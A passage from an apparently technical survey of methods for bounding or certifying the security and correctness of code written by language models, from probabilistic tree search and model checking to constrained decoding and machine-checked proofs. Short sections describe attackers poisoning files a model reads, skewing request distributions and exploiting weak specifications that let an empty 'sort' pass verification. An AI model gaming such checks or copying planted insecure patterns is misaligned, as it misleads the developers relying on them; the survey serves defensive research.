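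Nearly half of the 1,500 cases stayed open, largely because the models ran at a temperature of 1, which spreads some probability over many unlikely programs. When the developers lowered the temperature to 0.7 and allowed only the more probable tokens, Qwen3-4B had 102 risky prompts, 189 safe ones and 9 open ones. At temperature zero, it had 85 risky and 215 safe. A certificate is therefore valid only for the settings the developers verified, and a company should verify the settings its customers will use. Repeating a run with identical settings also changed the result for 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts, because the proof assumes exact probabilities and the software that ran the model returned slightly different ones each time.

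### Draft code and final answers

A reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning, often with draft code, before it gives its answer. Checking the draft code does not reliably show whether the final answer will be secure. The developers sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts from two reasoning models and bounded the probability of an acceptable answer after each chain. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the draft code passed the security check in 49 chains, but the final answer was certifiably risky in 11 of them (22%). With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the final answer was certifiably risky in 80 of the 164 chains whose draft code passed (49%).

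These numbers probably reflect incomplete drafts rather than models planning one thing and doing another. In the cases the developers inspected, the draft passed only because it stopped before the insecure line, which the answer then included. A draft that passes is therefore poor evidence that the answer is secure.

The experiment also showed why reasoning models are hard to certify. For the DeepSeek model, nine of the ten prompts were risky after some reasoning chains and safe after others. A bound for the prompt alone would have to cover every chain the model could write, and chains are usually far longer than 32 tokens. Sampling chains is feasible, but it makes the overall guarantee statistical again.

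### Searching only for bad outputs

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful output. They search the same kind of tree for harmful texts and add up the probabilities of those they find. This sum can't exceed the true probability wherever they search, so they can use an unproven method to guide the search. They compare the model's internal states on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, and first explore probable texts whose internal states resemble the harmful ones. If this guide is poor, the lower bound is still valid but too small to be useful.

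In one test, the prompt asked a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for Python packages for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three packages. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, sampling found no harmful answer and gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 9.2% for the probability of one. The guided search proved that the probability was at least 4.3 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 23 million. Together these results leave a range of more than six orders of magnitude, and there was little doubt that the probability was above zero. The harmful answers that the search found are probably more useful than the bound, because developers can train the model against them.

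The method cannot certify any prompt as safe, since it provides no upper limit on harm. *BEAVER* reimplemented the method and ran it on 50 of the insecure-code prompts with the same budget per prompt. The reimplementation certified 12 prompts as risky for one model and 13 for another, while the tree method certified 19 and 18. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Nazeri and colleagues, who designed their search for very rare outputs, because the test only checked whether bad outputs made up more than 10% of the probability.

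### Model checking

Model checking is an older technique for proving properties of systems that move from state to state. It suits text generation well, because each partial text can be a state and each token a move with a known probability. Such a system is a Markov chain. Users write the property in a logic called PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). For example,

P≤0.01 [F insecure]

means that the probability of ever reaching an insecure state is at most 1%, where F stands for "eventually". PCTL can also express conditions on unfinished programs, such as a requirement that at every point the model still has at least a 90% chance of finishing safely.

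Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, trimmed the tree at each step. They kept the most probable tokens until their total probability reached α or there were k of them, and sent the rest to a single end state. They checked text properties such as gendered words and reading ease. Even with trimming, five tokens from Mistral-7B, with α = 0.8 and k = 15, produced 255,085 states and took more than 13 hours.

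Their results are exact for the trimmed tree, which may be a small part of the full one. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, point out that the retained probability after L tokens is at least α^L, provided the limit of k tokens never takes effect first. This lower bound is only 33% for α = 0.8 and five tokens, and 0.6% for the longest of the earlier runs, which used α = 0.6 and ten tokens. Kapoor and colleagues treat the discarded probability as "unknown". Adding it to the probability of harm gives a valid upper bound, as adding the probability of unresolved texts does in the tree method. Reporting only the probability of harm found in the trimmed tree can make a model look much safer than has been proved.

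Trimmed trees can still reveal problems that testing at temperature zero would miss. Kapoor and colleagues tested four small models that all refused 100 harmful requests at temperature zero. The probability of harm in the trimmed tree was 0.002 for one of them and 0.211 for another. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, also found a probability of bad outputs that testing had missed, in a GPT-2 model that writes manufacturing plans and scored 100% on its test set. Manufacturing plans are more like programs than prose is, because the order of their steps matters. Spieker and colleagues also combined the verdicts on many inputs to estimate what share of the input population meets a requirement, which partly answers the objection that a proof about one prompt is too narrow.

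All of these methods check text. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) instead checks how a model's choices affect its surroundings. In one task, the model crosses a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with holes in it. Four of the five language models fell into a hole with a probability of at least 0.96, compared with 0.18 for a network trained on the task. The fifth provably never fell in, but it could reach only four squares and never the goal, so it was as safe and useless as a function that does nothing. The method needs a complete mathematical description of the surroundings and a model that always makes the same choice in the same state. A coding agent meets neither condition, because it works on a real computer and remembers earlier steps.

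### Patterns, prompts and access

In the insecure-code experiment, the oracle consisted of 26 text-search rules and 38 queries for patterns in the code's syntax, so the certificates bound the probability that generated code matches one of these patterns. Some substitute for an exact security check is unavoidable, because Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is secure, but static analysers both miss real flaws and flag harmless code. The oracle also does not check whether the code works. An empty answer or a refusal passes, so a safe verdict does not imply a high functional-and-secure rate. The method accepts any deterministic oracle, including a test suite, but a test suite needs finished programs, and few useful programs fit in 32 tokens.

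The cap of 32 tokens also makes risky verdicts more trustworthy than safe ones. The developers assume that once one of their patterns matches, it will still match however the program continues, so a longer program would still count as insecure. A safe verdict covers only the first 32 tokens, and the model could write the insecure line right after them.

Each proof covers one exact prompt, but verifying a short list of rewordings is practical. Verification takes an average of 4.7 seconds per prompt when many run together, so 1,000 rewordings would take about 80 minutes. At that rate, the 20 billion variants that Zhang and colleagues counted for a handful of typing errors would take about 3,000 years.

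The tree method needs the probability of each possible next token, but companies that offer models only as an online service often withhold these probabilities. Those companies can run the method on their own models, but their customers would have to trust the result.

### The cost of longer programs

Length is the most serious obstacle. If a model gives its preferred token a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most probable text has a probability below 0.001 after 66 tokens. At the tolerance in the experiment, the method would therefore stop before finishing any 200-token program, with the lower bound still at zero. Many of the choices that divide the probability are harmless, such as variable names or the wording of comments, but the method has to follow each of them separately. Merging equivalent texts would not be sound in general, because the model may continue them differently.

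For Qwen3-4B, reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 took 28 times as many runs and only lowered the number of undecided prompts from 176 to 99, out of 300. With longer programs, the method may still prove a prompt risky if the insecure line comes early, because it can reject an unfinished program as soon as a pattern matches. To prove a prompt safe, it has to finish programs that together hold 90% of the probability, which soon becomes impractical if the model spreads its probability over thousands of equivalent programs.

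## Statistical guarantees: voting, prediction sets and abstention

Sampling methods only run the model repeatedly, so they avoid the tree method's difficulty with long programs. They work on networks of any size, but their guarantees are statistical. For classifiers, sampling can certify that no small change to a given input alters the label. The guarantees for generated programs are weaker because they cover only the average over many requests.

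### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns a classifier f into a vote. It makes many copies of the input x, adds random noise to each, runs f on every copy and outputs the most common label. With Gaussian noise, each number in the input shifts by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose there are two labels and f gives the winning one to a noisy copy with probability p, where p is above 0.5. The vote then has the same winner for every input within a distance of

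R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, credit the formula to Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, who published it in 2019.

The formula works because the distributions of noisy copies around two nearby inputs overlap heavily, even if f changes its label abruptly between the inputs. In the worst case, f has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, and a change of size d lowers the winning label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of 0.3 lowers it from 0.9 to 0.75, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 0.5.

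Because p is unknown, the method estimates it from the votes. If 90 of 100 copies get the winning label, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on p is only 0.775, and the certified radius shrinks to 0.38. Cohen's worst-case analysis required 10,000 to 100,000 copies per input.

### From noise to renamed variables

Text has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes tokens at random. If two texts differ in r tokens and the method deletes each token with probability ψ, it deletes all the differences with probability ψ^r, leaving identical texts. Replacing r tokens can therefore lower the winning label's probability by at most 1 − ψ^r. With ψ = 0.9, three replacements can lower a probability of 0.9 only to about 0.63, which is still above one half, so the label doesn't change. This certifies a classifier in terms of edit distance, the number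 of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. *CluCERT* (2025) also certifies classifiers, but it replaces random words with similar ones.

Edit distance suits code poorly because renaming a variable that occurs ten times takes ten edits, and the bound above then falls to 0.25, too low to certify anything. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models for Intelligent Code Understanding* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions. Its method, ENBECOME, randomly picks 90% of the identifiers in a piece of code and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in each, making the same edit wherever the name occurs. It classifies 100 copies altered in this way and takes the majority label.

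ENBECOME was tested mainly on CodeBERT, a small model used to decide whether code contains a defect. On average, three published attacks fooled the unprotected model with 42.43% of their altered programs, and ENBECOME reduced this to 9.74%. Accuracy on unaltered code rose from 61.86% to 62.15%, although the abstract describes this 0.29-point difference as a drop. When the task was to recognise two pieces of code that do the same thing, attack success fell from 21.51% to 1.33% with no loss of accuracy. The results for larger models are less useful because CodeLlama's accuracy at finding defects was below the 50% expected from random guessing, both without ENBECOME (48.16%) and with it (45.75%).

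The average certified radius for defect detection was 1.63 identifiers, in code that averaged 6.55 identifiers. Each piece of code has its own whole-number radius, which may be zero, so the average does not guarantee that a particular piece withstands even one renaming.

The proof behind these radii has a gap. It assumes that each copy keeps k of the h identifiers and masks the rest. If an attacker has changed r identifiers, a copy is affected only when it keeps at least one of them, which has probability

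β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The certificate holds while p − βp stays above 0.5. With ten identifiers, one of them kept, and p = 0.9, it covers up to four changes. Masking makes the copies of the original and the attacked code identical, and the argument depends on this. But ENBECOME only edits characters, so "env" might become "enQv", which still reveals much of the original name. The published radii are therefore unproved for the method that produced them. Replacing each chosen name with the same placeholder would close this gap.

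The proof also multiplies p by β, which assumes that the classifier's success is unrelated to which names a copy keeps. Subtracting β alone would avoid that assumption and reduce the radius in the example only from four to three. The attack results do not depend on the proof, so they remain good experimental evidence.

ENBECOME protects models that classify code, so even a corrected certificate would cover only the predicted label and would offer no guarantee for models that generate code.

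### Voting on whole programs

Voting works only when answers can match, but a model may never write the same text twice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes each of two equivalent programs with a probability of 30%. The model's confidence in their shared behaviour should be 60%, but counting identical texts gives 30%. Grouping similar texts does not solve this, because changing "<" to "<=" barely alters a program's text but can change its result.

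The vote should therefore group programs by behaviour. Since no algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs, Ravuri and Amarasinghe run every program on a set of generated inputs and group those whose outputs all match. They return a program from the largest group if that group contains a large enough share of the programs, and otherwise return nothing. With 100 programs per task from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, this method cut the error rate of the returned answers on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from about 65% to 2%. With a stricter threshold, it made no errors and still answered 15.6% of the tasks.

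Whether two programs count as equivalent depends on the test inputs. If the programs differ on a share δ of inputs, the probability that m random inputs all miss the difference is (1 − δ)^m. For δ = 1%, this probability is 37% with 100 inputs and less than 1% with 500. In the experiment, however, a language model proposed the inputs, so they were not random draws from the inputs the program would receive in use. If the inputs were all ordinary email addresses, the two database lookups would again count as equivalent and vote together.

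In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) found in tests with Gemini models that the inputs affected accuracy more than the voting rule did. Changing the source of the inputs moved accuracy by up to 11.3 percentage points, while three behaviour-based voting rules differed by at most 1.4 points on the same inputs. On two standard benchmarks, all three rules scored within 2.4 points of taking the first program that parsed. Agreement therefore seems more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer than for choosing a better one.

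Requiring identical outputs is also a problem when a task has more than one correct output. For example, a request to sort customers by age leaves open how to order customers of the same age, so correct programs may return different lists. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) handles such differences by choosing the program that agrees most with the others across all inputs. Ravuri and Amarasinghe exclude such tasks, as does *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026).

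Agreement does not prove correctness either. Ravuri and Amarasinghe prove a bound on false acceptance, but it covers only sampling error. For example, with 100 samples and a 70% threshold, a group whose true share is 50% passes with a probability of at most about 1 in 3,700. A mistake the model makes consistently can still win the vote by a wide margin. In their experiments, the few remaining errors came from misread tasks. A habitual security flaw would win in the same way.

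### Reducing a program to a label

None of these voting guarantees covers a changed request. Seferis and colleagues extend smoothing to generated output by adding a classifier, which they call an oracle, after the model. It might label each answer harmful or harmless, or group answers that mean the same. The vote then counts these labels, and the usual radius applies. They tested this on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, and added noise only to the image. The radius with 100 noisy copies was about half the radius with 10,000.

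Their theory allows the oracle to make mistakes. If it flips each label with probability ε, where ε is below 0.5, and the winning label's observed share is q, the true share is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For q = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, p is 0.875. When q is above 0.5, p is never below q, so a radius calculated from q is safe even if ε is unknown.

This conclusion requires the oracle to err equally often in both directions, which is unrealistic for security. Suppose a static analyser passes every secure program and 40% of insecure ones. If 40% of generated programs are secure, the analyser passes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of them, and the vote labels the output secure. The certificate would then guarantee a stable verdict from the analyser even though most of the programs are insecure.

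Certifying a code model this way would also require a suitable kind of noise for requests, a problem that Seferis and colleagues leave open. Random deletion has a proof, but a request that has lost 90% of its words rarely still describes a program. Finally, the vote produces a label rather than the program the developer needs, so a certificate that "secure" wins the vote does not establish that the particular program the system returns is secure.

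### Programs with holes

Guarantees designed for generated code do not cover a radius of changes to the prompt. Those based on a calibration set, a sample of requests with known solutions, apply to future requests as a group, while *BEAVER* bounds the probability of a bad program for one exact prompt.

Khakhar, Mell and Bastani (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code*, replace the uncertain parts of a program with holes. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The result is a partial program, which represents every program that someone could get by filling the holes. For the database lookup, it might be

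```python
cursor.execute(??)
```

The algorithm parses a complete program into a syntax tree, in which each expression or statement is a branch. Each leaf has a score of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so unlikely leaves have higher scores. For a threshold τ, an optimiser removes the fewest nodes needed to bring the total score of the remaining leaves to at most τ, while making no more than a fixed number of holes. A lower τ therefore removes more of the program.

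To choose τ, the algorithm counts misses on the calibration set. A miss is a task for which no way of filling the holes gives the reference solution. The algorithm takes the highest τ with at most k misses, where k is the largest number that satisfies

P(Bin(n, ε) ≤ k) < δ

Here n is the number of calibration tasks and Bin(n, ε) is the number of misses if the true miss rate were ε. With 100 tasks, ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.01, k is 6. Then, with 99% confidence, the partial program can be completed to the correct one for at least 85% of future requests.

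A single hole covering the whole program would always satisfy this guarantee, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on how much code is left. At ε = 0.15, the method removed about 45% of the nodes from database queries and about 55% from Python programs. These results came from PICARD and Codex, which are far weaker than current models, and a better model should need smaller holes.

Khakhar and colleagues count a program as correct only if it matches one reference program, so a correct program with different variable names can be marked wrong. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, generate 20 more programs for each calibration task and add those that pass its tests to the list of correct solutions. They also drop the requirement that the partial programs for different thresholds fit inside one another. At the same level of risk, their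 method removed up to 24.5% less code. It can still remove most of a program. A version that saved time by accepting some programs untested had to remove 71.8% of the nodes to guarantee 85.5% coverage on one benchmark.

The guarantee also does little for security. The partial lookup above contains both the safe version and the one open to SQL injection, so the developer still has to choose between them. In practice, the holes direct a reviewer's attention to the uncertain parts of the program, but there will be no hole where the model assigns high probability to an insecure line.

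### Refusing to answer

A system can instead return complete programs, but only when it is confident enough. In *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, Jeong, Kim and Park (2026) score each program by the average log-probability of its tokens. To limit the share of wrong programs among those returned, the system returns a program if its score is at least τ and otherwise answers "I don't know".

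Calibration requires many tests, which Jeong and colleagues generate by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on random inputs and keeps altering them to reach new parts of the code. They fuzz each reference solution and record at least 600 input-output pairs as tests. They then run the model's programs on these tests and choose the lowest τ at which an upper confidence bound on the share of wrong programs stays within the limit. The bound includes an extra five percentage points for the chance that the tests misjudge a program. They also propose FuzzEval, a method that uses fuzzed tests to score models in general.

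The table gives their averages for GPT-4o over repeated random splits of the data. The confidence level was 90%.

| Benchmark | Limit on wrong programs | Wrong if always answering | Wrong among those returned | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS-f | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| MBPP-f | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 99.6% |
| HumanEval-f | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| Mercury-f | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |

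Only APPS-f really tests the method, because GPT-4o was already within the limit on the other benchmarks without abstaining. On HumanEval-f the system still refused most requests, probably because the benchmark is small, which makes the confidence bound loose. Fuzzing made little difference on APPS-f. When calibrated with 21 of the benchmark's own tests per problem, the system produced 22.6% wrong programs and answered 33.9% of requests.

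These results use a lenient definition of correctness, under which a program counts as correct if it passes at least 65% of the tests that the fuzzer could generate, with 95% confidence. Passing seven tests in a row shows this, since 0.65⁷ is just under 0.05. A program that fails on a third of its inputs could therefore count as correct. With a stricter threshold, the system would answer fewer requests or need a better model. The unsafe database lookup would also pass, because the tests check only functionality. Adding security tests to the suite could in principle bound the share of returned programs that are not both functional and secure.

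Token probability is a crude score, and with CodeLlama the algorithm found no threshold that met the limit. When the score also included the results of a few held-out tests, the algorithm reduced wrong programs from 49.1% to 14.5% with GPT-3.5 Turbo on a version of MBPP-f, while answering 57.6% of requests. However, those tests came from the reference solution, which a developer with a new request does not have.

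### When an attacker chooses the requests

Prediction sets and selective generation both assume that future requests are independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration data. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits their guarantee when the distribution shifts. Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across requests. If 5% of requests involve database lookups and the system gets all of them wrong, it can still meet a 30% limit on wrong programs.

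An attacker can exploit this by sending only requests that fail. Suppose a prediction-set method guarantees a miss rate of at most 15%, and one request in ten comes from an attacker. If the method misses on all of the attacker's requests, the overall miss rate can rise to 0.9 × 15% + 10% = 23.5%. Recalibrating on attacked requests would restore the guarantee only for attacks that resemble those in the new sample.

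An attacker who controls material that the model reads can do more damage, because the developer's request stays ordinary. Pearce and colleagues found with Copilot that one vulnerable function in a file can make most of the generated programs vulnerable. If a model copies a pattern from the file, it probably gives each token a high probability, so a system that abstains when token probabilities are low would return the vulnerable program.

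## Guarantees on the program: constrained decoding and machine-checked proofs

The guarantees so far cover either particular prompts or an average over many requests. A rule that every program must satisfy covers whatever the model writes, even if the request was malicious or someone poisoned the training data. Like a compiler, the checker examines only the program, so the network's size doesn't matter. However, the model may rarely write a program that passes, and the rule may leave out something important.

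### Blocking invalid tokens

The simplest method is to let the model finish, check the program and discard it if it fails. Constrained decoding applies the rule earlier, by blocking every next token that would make a valid program impossible. If L is the set of valid programs, the text written so far must always belong to

Lᵖ = {s : s followed by some text s′ is in L}

The software draws a token from the model's distribution and tests whether the extended text is still in Lᵖ. If it isn't, the software sets that token's probability to zero and draws again. The model can stop only when the text is in L, so every program it finishes is valid.

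Most early systems enforced only grammar, such as matching brackets. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that grammar errors accounted for only 6% of the compile errors that six open-weight models made in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The other 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that needs text, so they built a constraint that enforces types.

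Types are harder to enforce on an unfinished program. In one example, CodeLlama 34B had written this much:

```typescript
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

In the partial call `parseInt(num`, the function needs text, but `num` is a number. An ordinary type checker accepts only complete programs, so it can't determine whether some continuation would make the call valid. Without constraints, the model continued with `, 10)`, which leaves the error in place. Continuing with `.toString()` fixes it by converting the number to text. To find such continuations, the software searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations that turn one type into another. Chains of operations can be arbitrarily long, so the software limits the search and sometimes blocks code that the model could have completed correctly.

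Mündler and colleagues let each model write freely first and regenerated only the programs that did not compile. On HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, this reduced the number of non-compiling programs by 75% and 56%. A perfect grammar constraint would have reduced it by only 9% and 5%. Functional correctness improved much less, by a relative average of 3.5%. The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, went from solving 79.6% of the HumanEval tasks to 81.8%. Some compile errors remained because a model that couldn't use its most likely token got stuck in a loop, such as an endless chain of text conversions, until it ran out of time.

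Types alone also do little for security. The query is text in both versions of the database lookup, so both type-check. A library could help by accepting only a special query type reserved for text written into the program. Joining a visitor's email into the query would then be a type error.

### Rules that users can define

Building a constraint for one type system took more than 11,000 lines of code. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead lets users define their own rules by supplying a grammar and pruners, which are functions that remove unacceptable programs from a set of programs.

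Suppose the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and it has written "1+2" so far. The software blocks "+" as the next token because that would end the second number at 2, which is even. It allows another "2" because the number could still become 221. The software stores the infinitely many possible continuations as a finite description that refers to itself, much as "a sum is either a number or a sum plus a number" describes every sum. It then applies the pruners to this description and checks whether any program is left.

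In one test, models had to rewrite a short program without changing what it computes. Program equivalence is undecidable in general, so the constraint accepts only rewrites that follow from a fixed list of rules. In 50 attempts on ten programs, CodeLlama-13B succeeded 13 times without constraints and 38 times with them. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7b went from 0 to 45. These are small models working in an unfamiliar miniature language, so stronger models would probably gain less. The checks added about 50 to 560 milliseconds per token, while CodeLlama-13B normally took 81 milliseconds per token on the same hardware.

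Some safety rules depend on the values that variables can take. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDecode*, give this unfinished C function as an example:

```c
void foo(int num) { int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;
```

The program requests memory with `malloc`, which returns a null pointer if none is available, and then writes to the returned address. It also divides by a number that may be zero. Later code cannot remove either risk, so the software should have blocked this line unless earlier code checked both values. To decide whether to block a line, the software translates the partial program into logical formulas and uses an automatic solver to check whether a safe completion exists.

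On 77 tasks with CodeLlama-13B, between 22% and 25% of solver queries reached the five-second limit without an answer. Rejecting a token whenever this happens would preserve the guarantee but block good programs. Maghera and colleagues instead accepted such tokens provisionally and relied on later queries, which cover the whole text again. However, their software could not go back when a later query failed. It also has no model of memory, so a program could pass and still write past the end of an array. They give examples to show that the method works but don't count how many finished programs were safe, so it is best seen as a proof of concept. Queries were usually easier at the end of a statement than in the middle of an expression, which suggests checking less often than at every token.

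### When constraints make programs worse

Constrained decoding changes how often a model writes each valid program, even if the constraint is perfect. Suppose a model starts a program with token A 90% of the time and with token B 10% of the time. Only 1% of the programs that start with A are valid, but all of those that start with B are. If the model writes freely and a checker discards the invalid programs, about 92% of the remaining ones start with B. Constrained decoding still starts with A 90% of the time, because A can lead to a valid program, and it then forces the model into continuations it would rarely have written.

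The special query type for database lookups would have a similar problem. When the software blocks the visitor's email, the model has already written the quotation mark meant to go before it. Constrained decoding cannot erase that mark, so the finished program might have valid types but send the database a broken query.

The distortion is worse when the constraint also blocks valid programs. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) repeated the TypeScript experiment but applied the constraint to every program from the start. At low temperature, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval tasks without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Unconstrained models did better in nearly every setting, and the difference was not significant in the rest.

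One task was to count even and odd palindromes. Without the constraint, a small model called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows. The constraint does not support calls to functions defined later, so after writing "is", the model could only continue with the name of an existing function, such as `isNaN`. The resulting program had valid types but gave wrong answers. Of 4,231 programs that this model wrote without the constraint and that compiled, the constraint would have rejected 982 (23%).

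To isolate this effect, Biagiola and colleagues had models write configuration files in TOML, a format simple enough for a grammar to cover all its syntax. They then removed small features from the grammar. The table gives the share of files that exactly matched the reference solution.

| Model | No constraint | Full grammar | Grammar that forbids a space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
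| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The full grammar helped the smallest model a great deal but did not help the largest. Forbidding one optional space ruined the largest model's output, mostly because generation timed out, even though the restricted grammar can still express every configuration.

The two TypeScript experiments are compatible. Mündler and colleagues used the constraint only after a program had failed to compile, so it could not damage programs that already compiled. That is the sensible way to use an incomplete constraint. Training the model to write programs that the constraint accepts also helps, but it raised Qwen2.5 32B's constrained score only to 77.6%, still below its unconstrained score.

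### Returning compiler errors to the model

Another option is to tell the model what it did wrong and let it revise its code. Coding agents already do this when they compile a finished file and read the errors. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) returns the errors while the model is still writing. The team includes four of the researchers behind type-constrained decoding.

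The software checks unfinished programs in Rust, a language whose strict rules prevent most memory errors. It completes the program by closing open brackets and putting placeholders where code is missing, then runs the ordinary Rust compiler on the result. In one example, the model wrote code that kept a reference to the first part of a message, deleted that part and then tried to use the reference. The compiler can report this error as soon as the model starts writing the code that uses the reference, several lines before the function ends. The model receives the error message and starts again, so it can correct the earlier line that caused the problem.

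The placeholders fit any type, so the compiler doesn't reject a partial program that the model could still complete. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved this property for a small Rust-like language and argue informally that it also holds for real Rust. The placeholders can hide some errors until later, but a final run of the compiler catches them.

The evaluation covered seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3 Codex, on translating C libraries into Rust and on using recently changed libraries. On average, 65.9% of outputs failed to compile without feedback, 20.7% failed with ordinary feedback on finished files, and 13.1% failed when the models also received early feedback during writing. Adding early feedback gave the best functional correctness in 11 of 14 comparisons, though often by a small margin. For Opus 4.8 on the changed libraries, correctness rose from 43.3% without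 feedback to 85.0% with ordinary feedback and 86.7% with early feedback added. Most of the benefit came from ordinary feedback, at least for the strongest models.

Unlike constrained decoding, this method doesn't need the model's token probabilities. It provides the same certainty, because a program that passes the final compiler check obeys the compiler's rules no matter how the model produced it. Constraints and feedback only affect how often and how quickly a model produces such a program.

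### Programs with proofs

Unlike the rules a compiler enforces on every program, a formal specification states what one particular program must do. In verified generation, the model writes a program and a proof that it meets its specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the pair. Rice's theorem does not prevent proof checking, but the checker may reject a correct program if its proof is inadequate.

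*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) includes a task to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification's precondition requires both inputs to contain only zeros and ones. Its postcondition requires the output to contain only zeros and ones and to have a value equal to the sum of the two input values. The model can use any method of addition that meets this specification.

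If the program contains a loop, the proof usually needs an invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass. For addition, it might say that the digits written so far, together with the carry, represent the sum of the digits read so far. The checker confirms that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop ends, so the proof covers lists of every length.

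Bursuc and colleagues used Dafny, Verus (an extension of Rust) and Lean. Dafny and Verus translate the program and its specification into formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. In Lean, the model usually has to write more of the proof itself, but a small core program checks every step, so users have to trust less software. On most tasks, each of the nine models got five attempts, and it saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

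The headline success rates were 82.2% for Dafny, 44.2% for Verus and 26.8% for Lean. These count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, and the best single models did considerably worse. The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are more than a year old. *AlgoVeri* (2026) provides newer results on harder tasks covering classical algorithms, and also checks whether a verified program does what the task asked.

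| Language | Best single model in 2025 | Any of nine models in 2025 | Gemini-3 Flash on AlgoVeri | GPT-5.3 Codex on AlgoVeri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 42.9% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.2% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% | 7.8% | 11.7% |

Scores on AlgoVeri are lower because its tasks are harder and its standard is stricter. When the tasks stayed the same, models improved quickly. On DafnyBench, where a model only has to add the missing proof to an existing program, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in September 2025. But most of the vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, so none of these results shows that models can verify a large application.

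A failed attempt wastes time but does no harm, because the checker rejects it. The success rate therefore matters less for security than what an accepted program can still do wrong.

### Attacking the specification

An attacker who controls the prompt, the training data or the model's parameters cannot make a sound checker accept a false proof. The attacker can still exploit a specification that asks for too little. Take this one for sorting a list, written in Dafny:

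```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition. It requires that whenever position i comes before position j in the output r, the number at i is no larger than the number at j. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two positions that could break the rule, so the proof succeeds.

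Obvious fixes to the specification leave gaps too. If the output must have the same length as the input, a list of zeros passes. If every number in the output must also come from the input, the program can repeat one input number. If every input number must appear in the output as well, the program can still turn [1, 2, 2] into [1, 1, 2]. The specification must require each number to occur equally often in both lists, which Dafny expresses as `multiset(r) == multiset(a)`.

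Such mistakes are common in practice. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of solutions that had passed the checker and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. On AlgoVeri, Gemini-3 Flash's success rate in Dafny fell by about 15% when the benchmark excluded verified programs that did not follow the instructions.

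The risk grows if the model also writes the specification, because a reworded or malicious prompt can then weaken the specification along with the program. Models are also less reliable at this task. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), five of seven models produced no verified program from a plain description of the problem. The best, Gemma 4-31B, solved 54.55% of the problems with five tries at each. None of the models the paper names was among the strongest available, so the result is weak evidence of what the best models can do.

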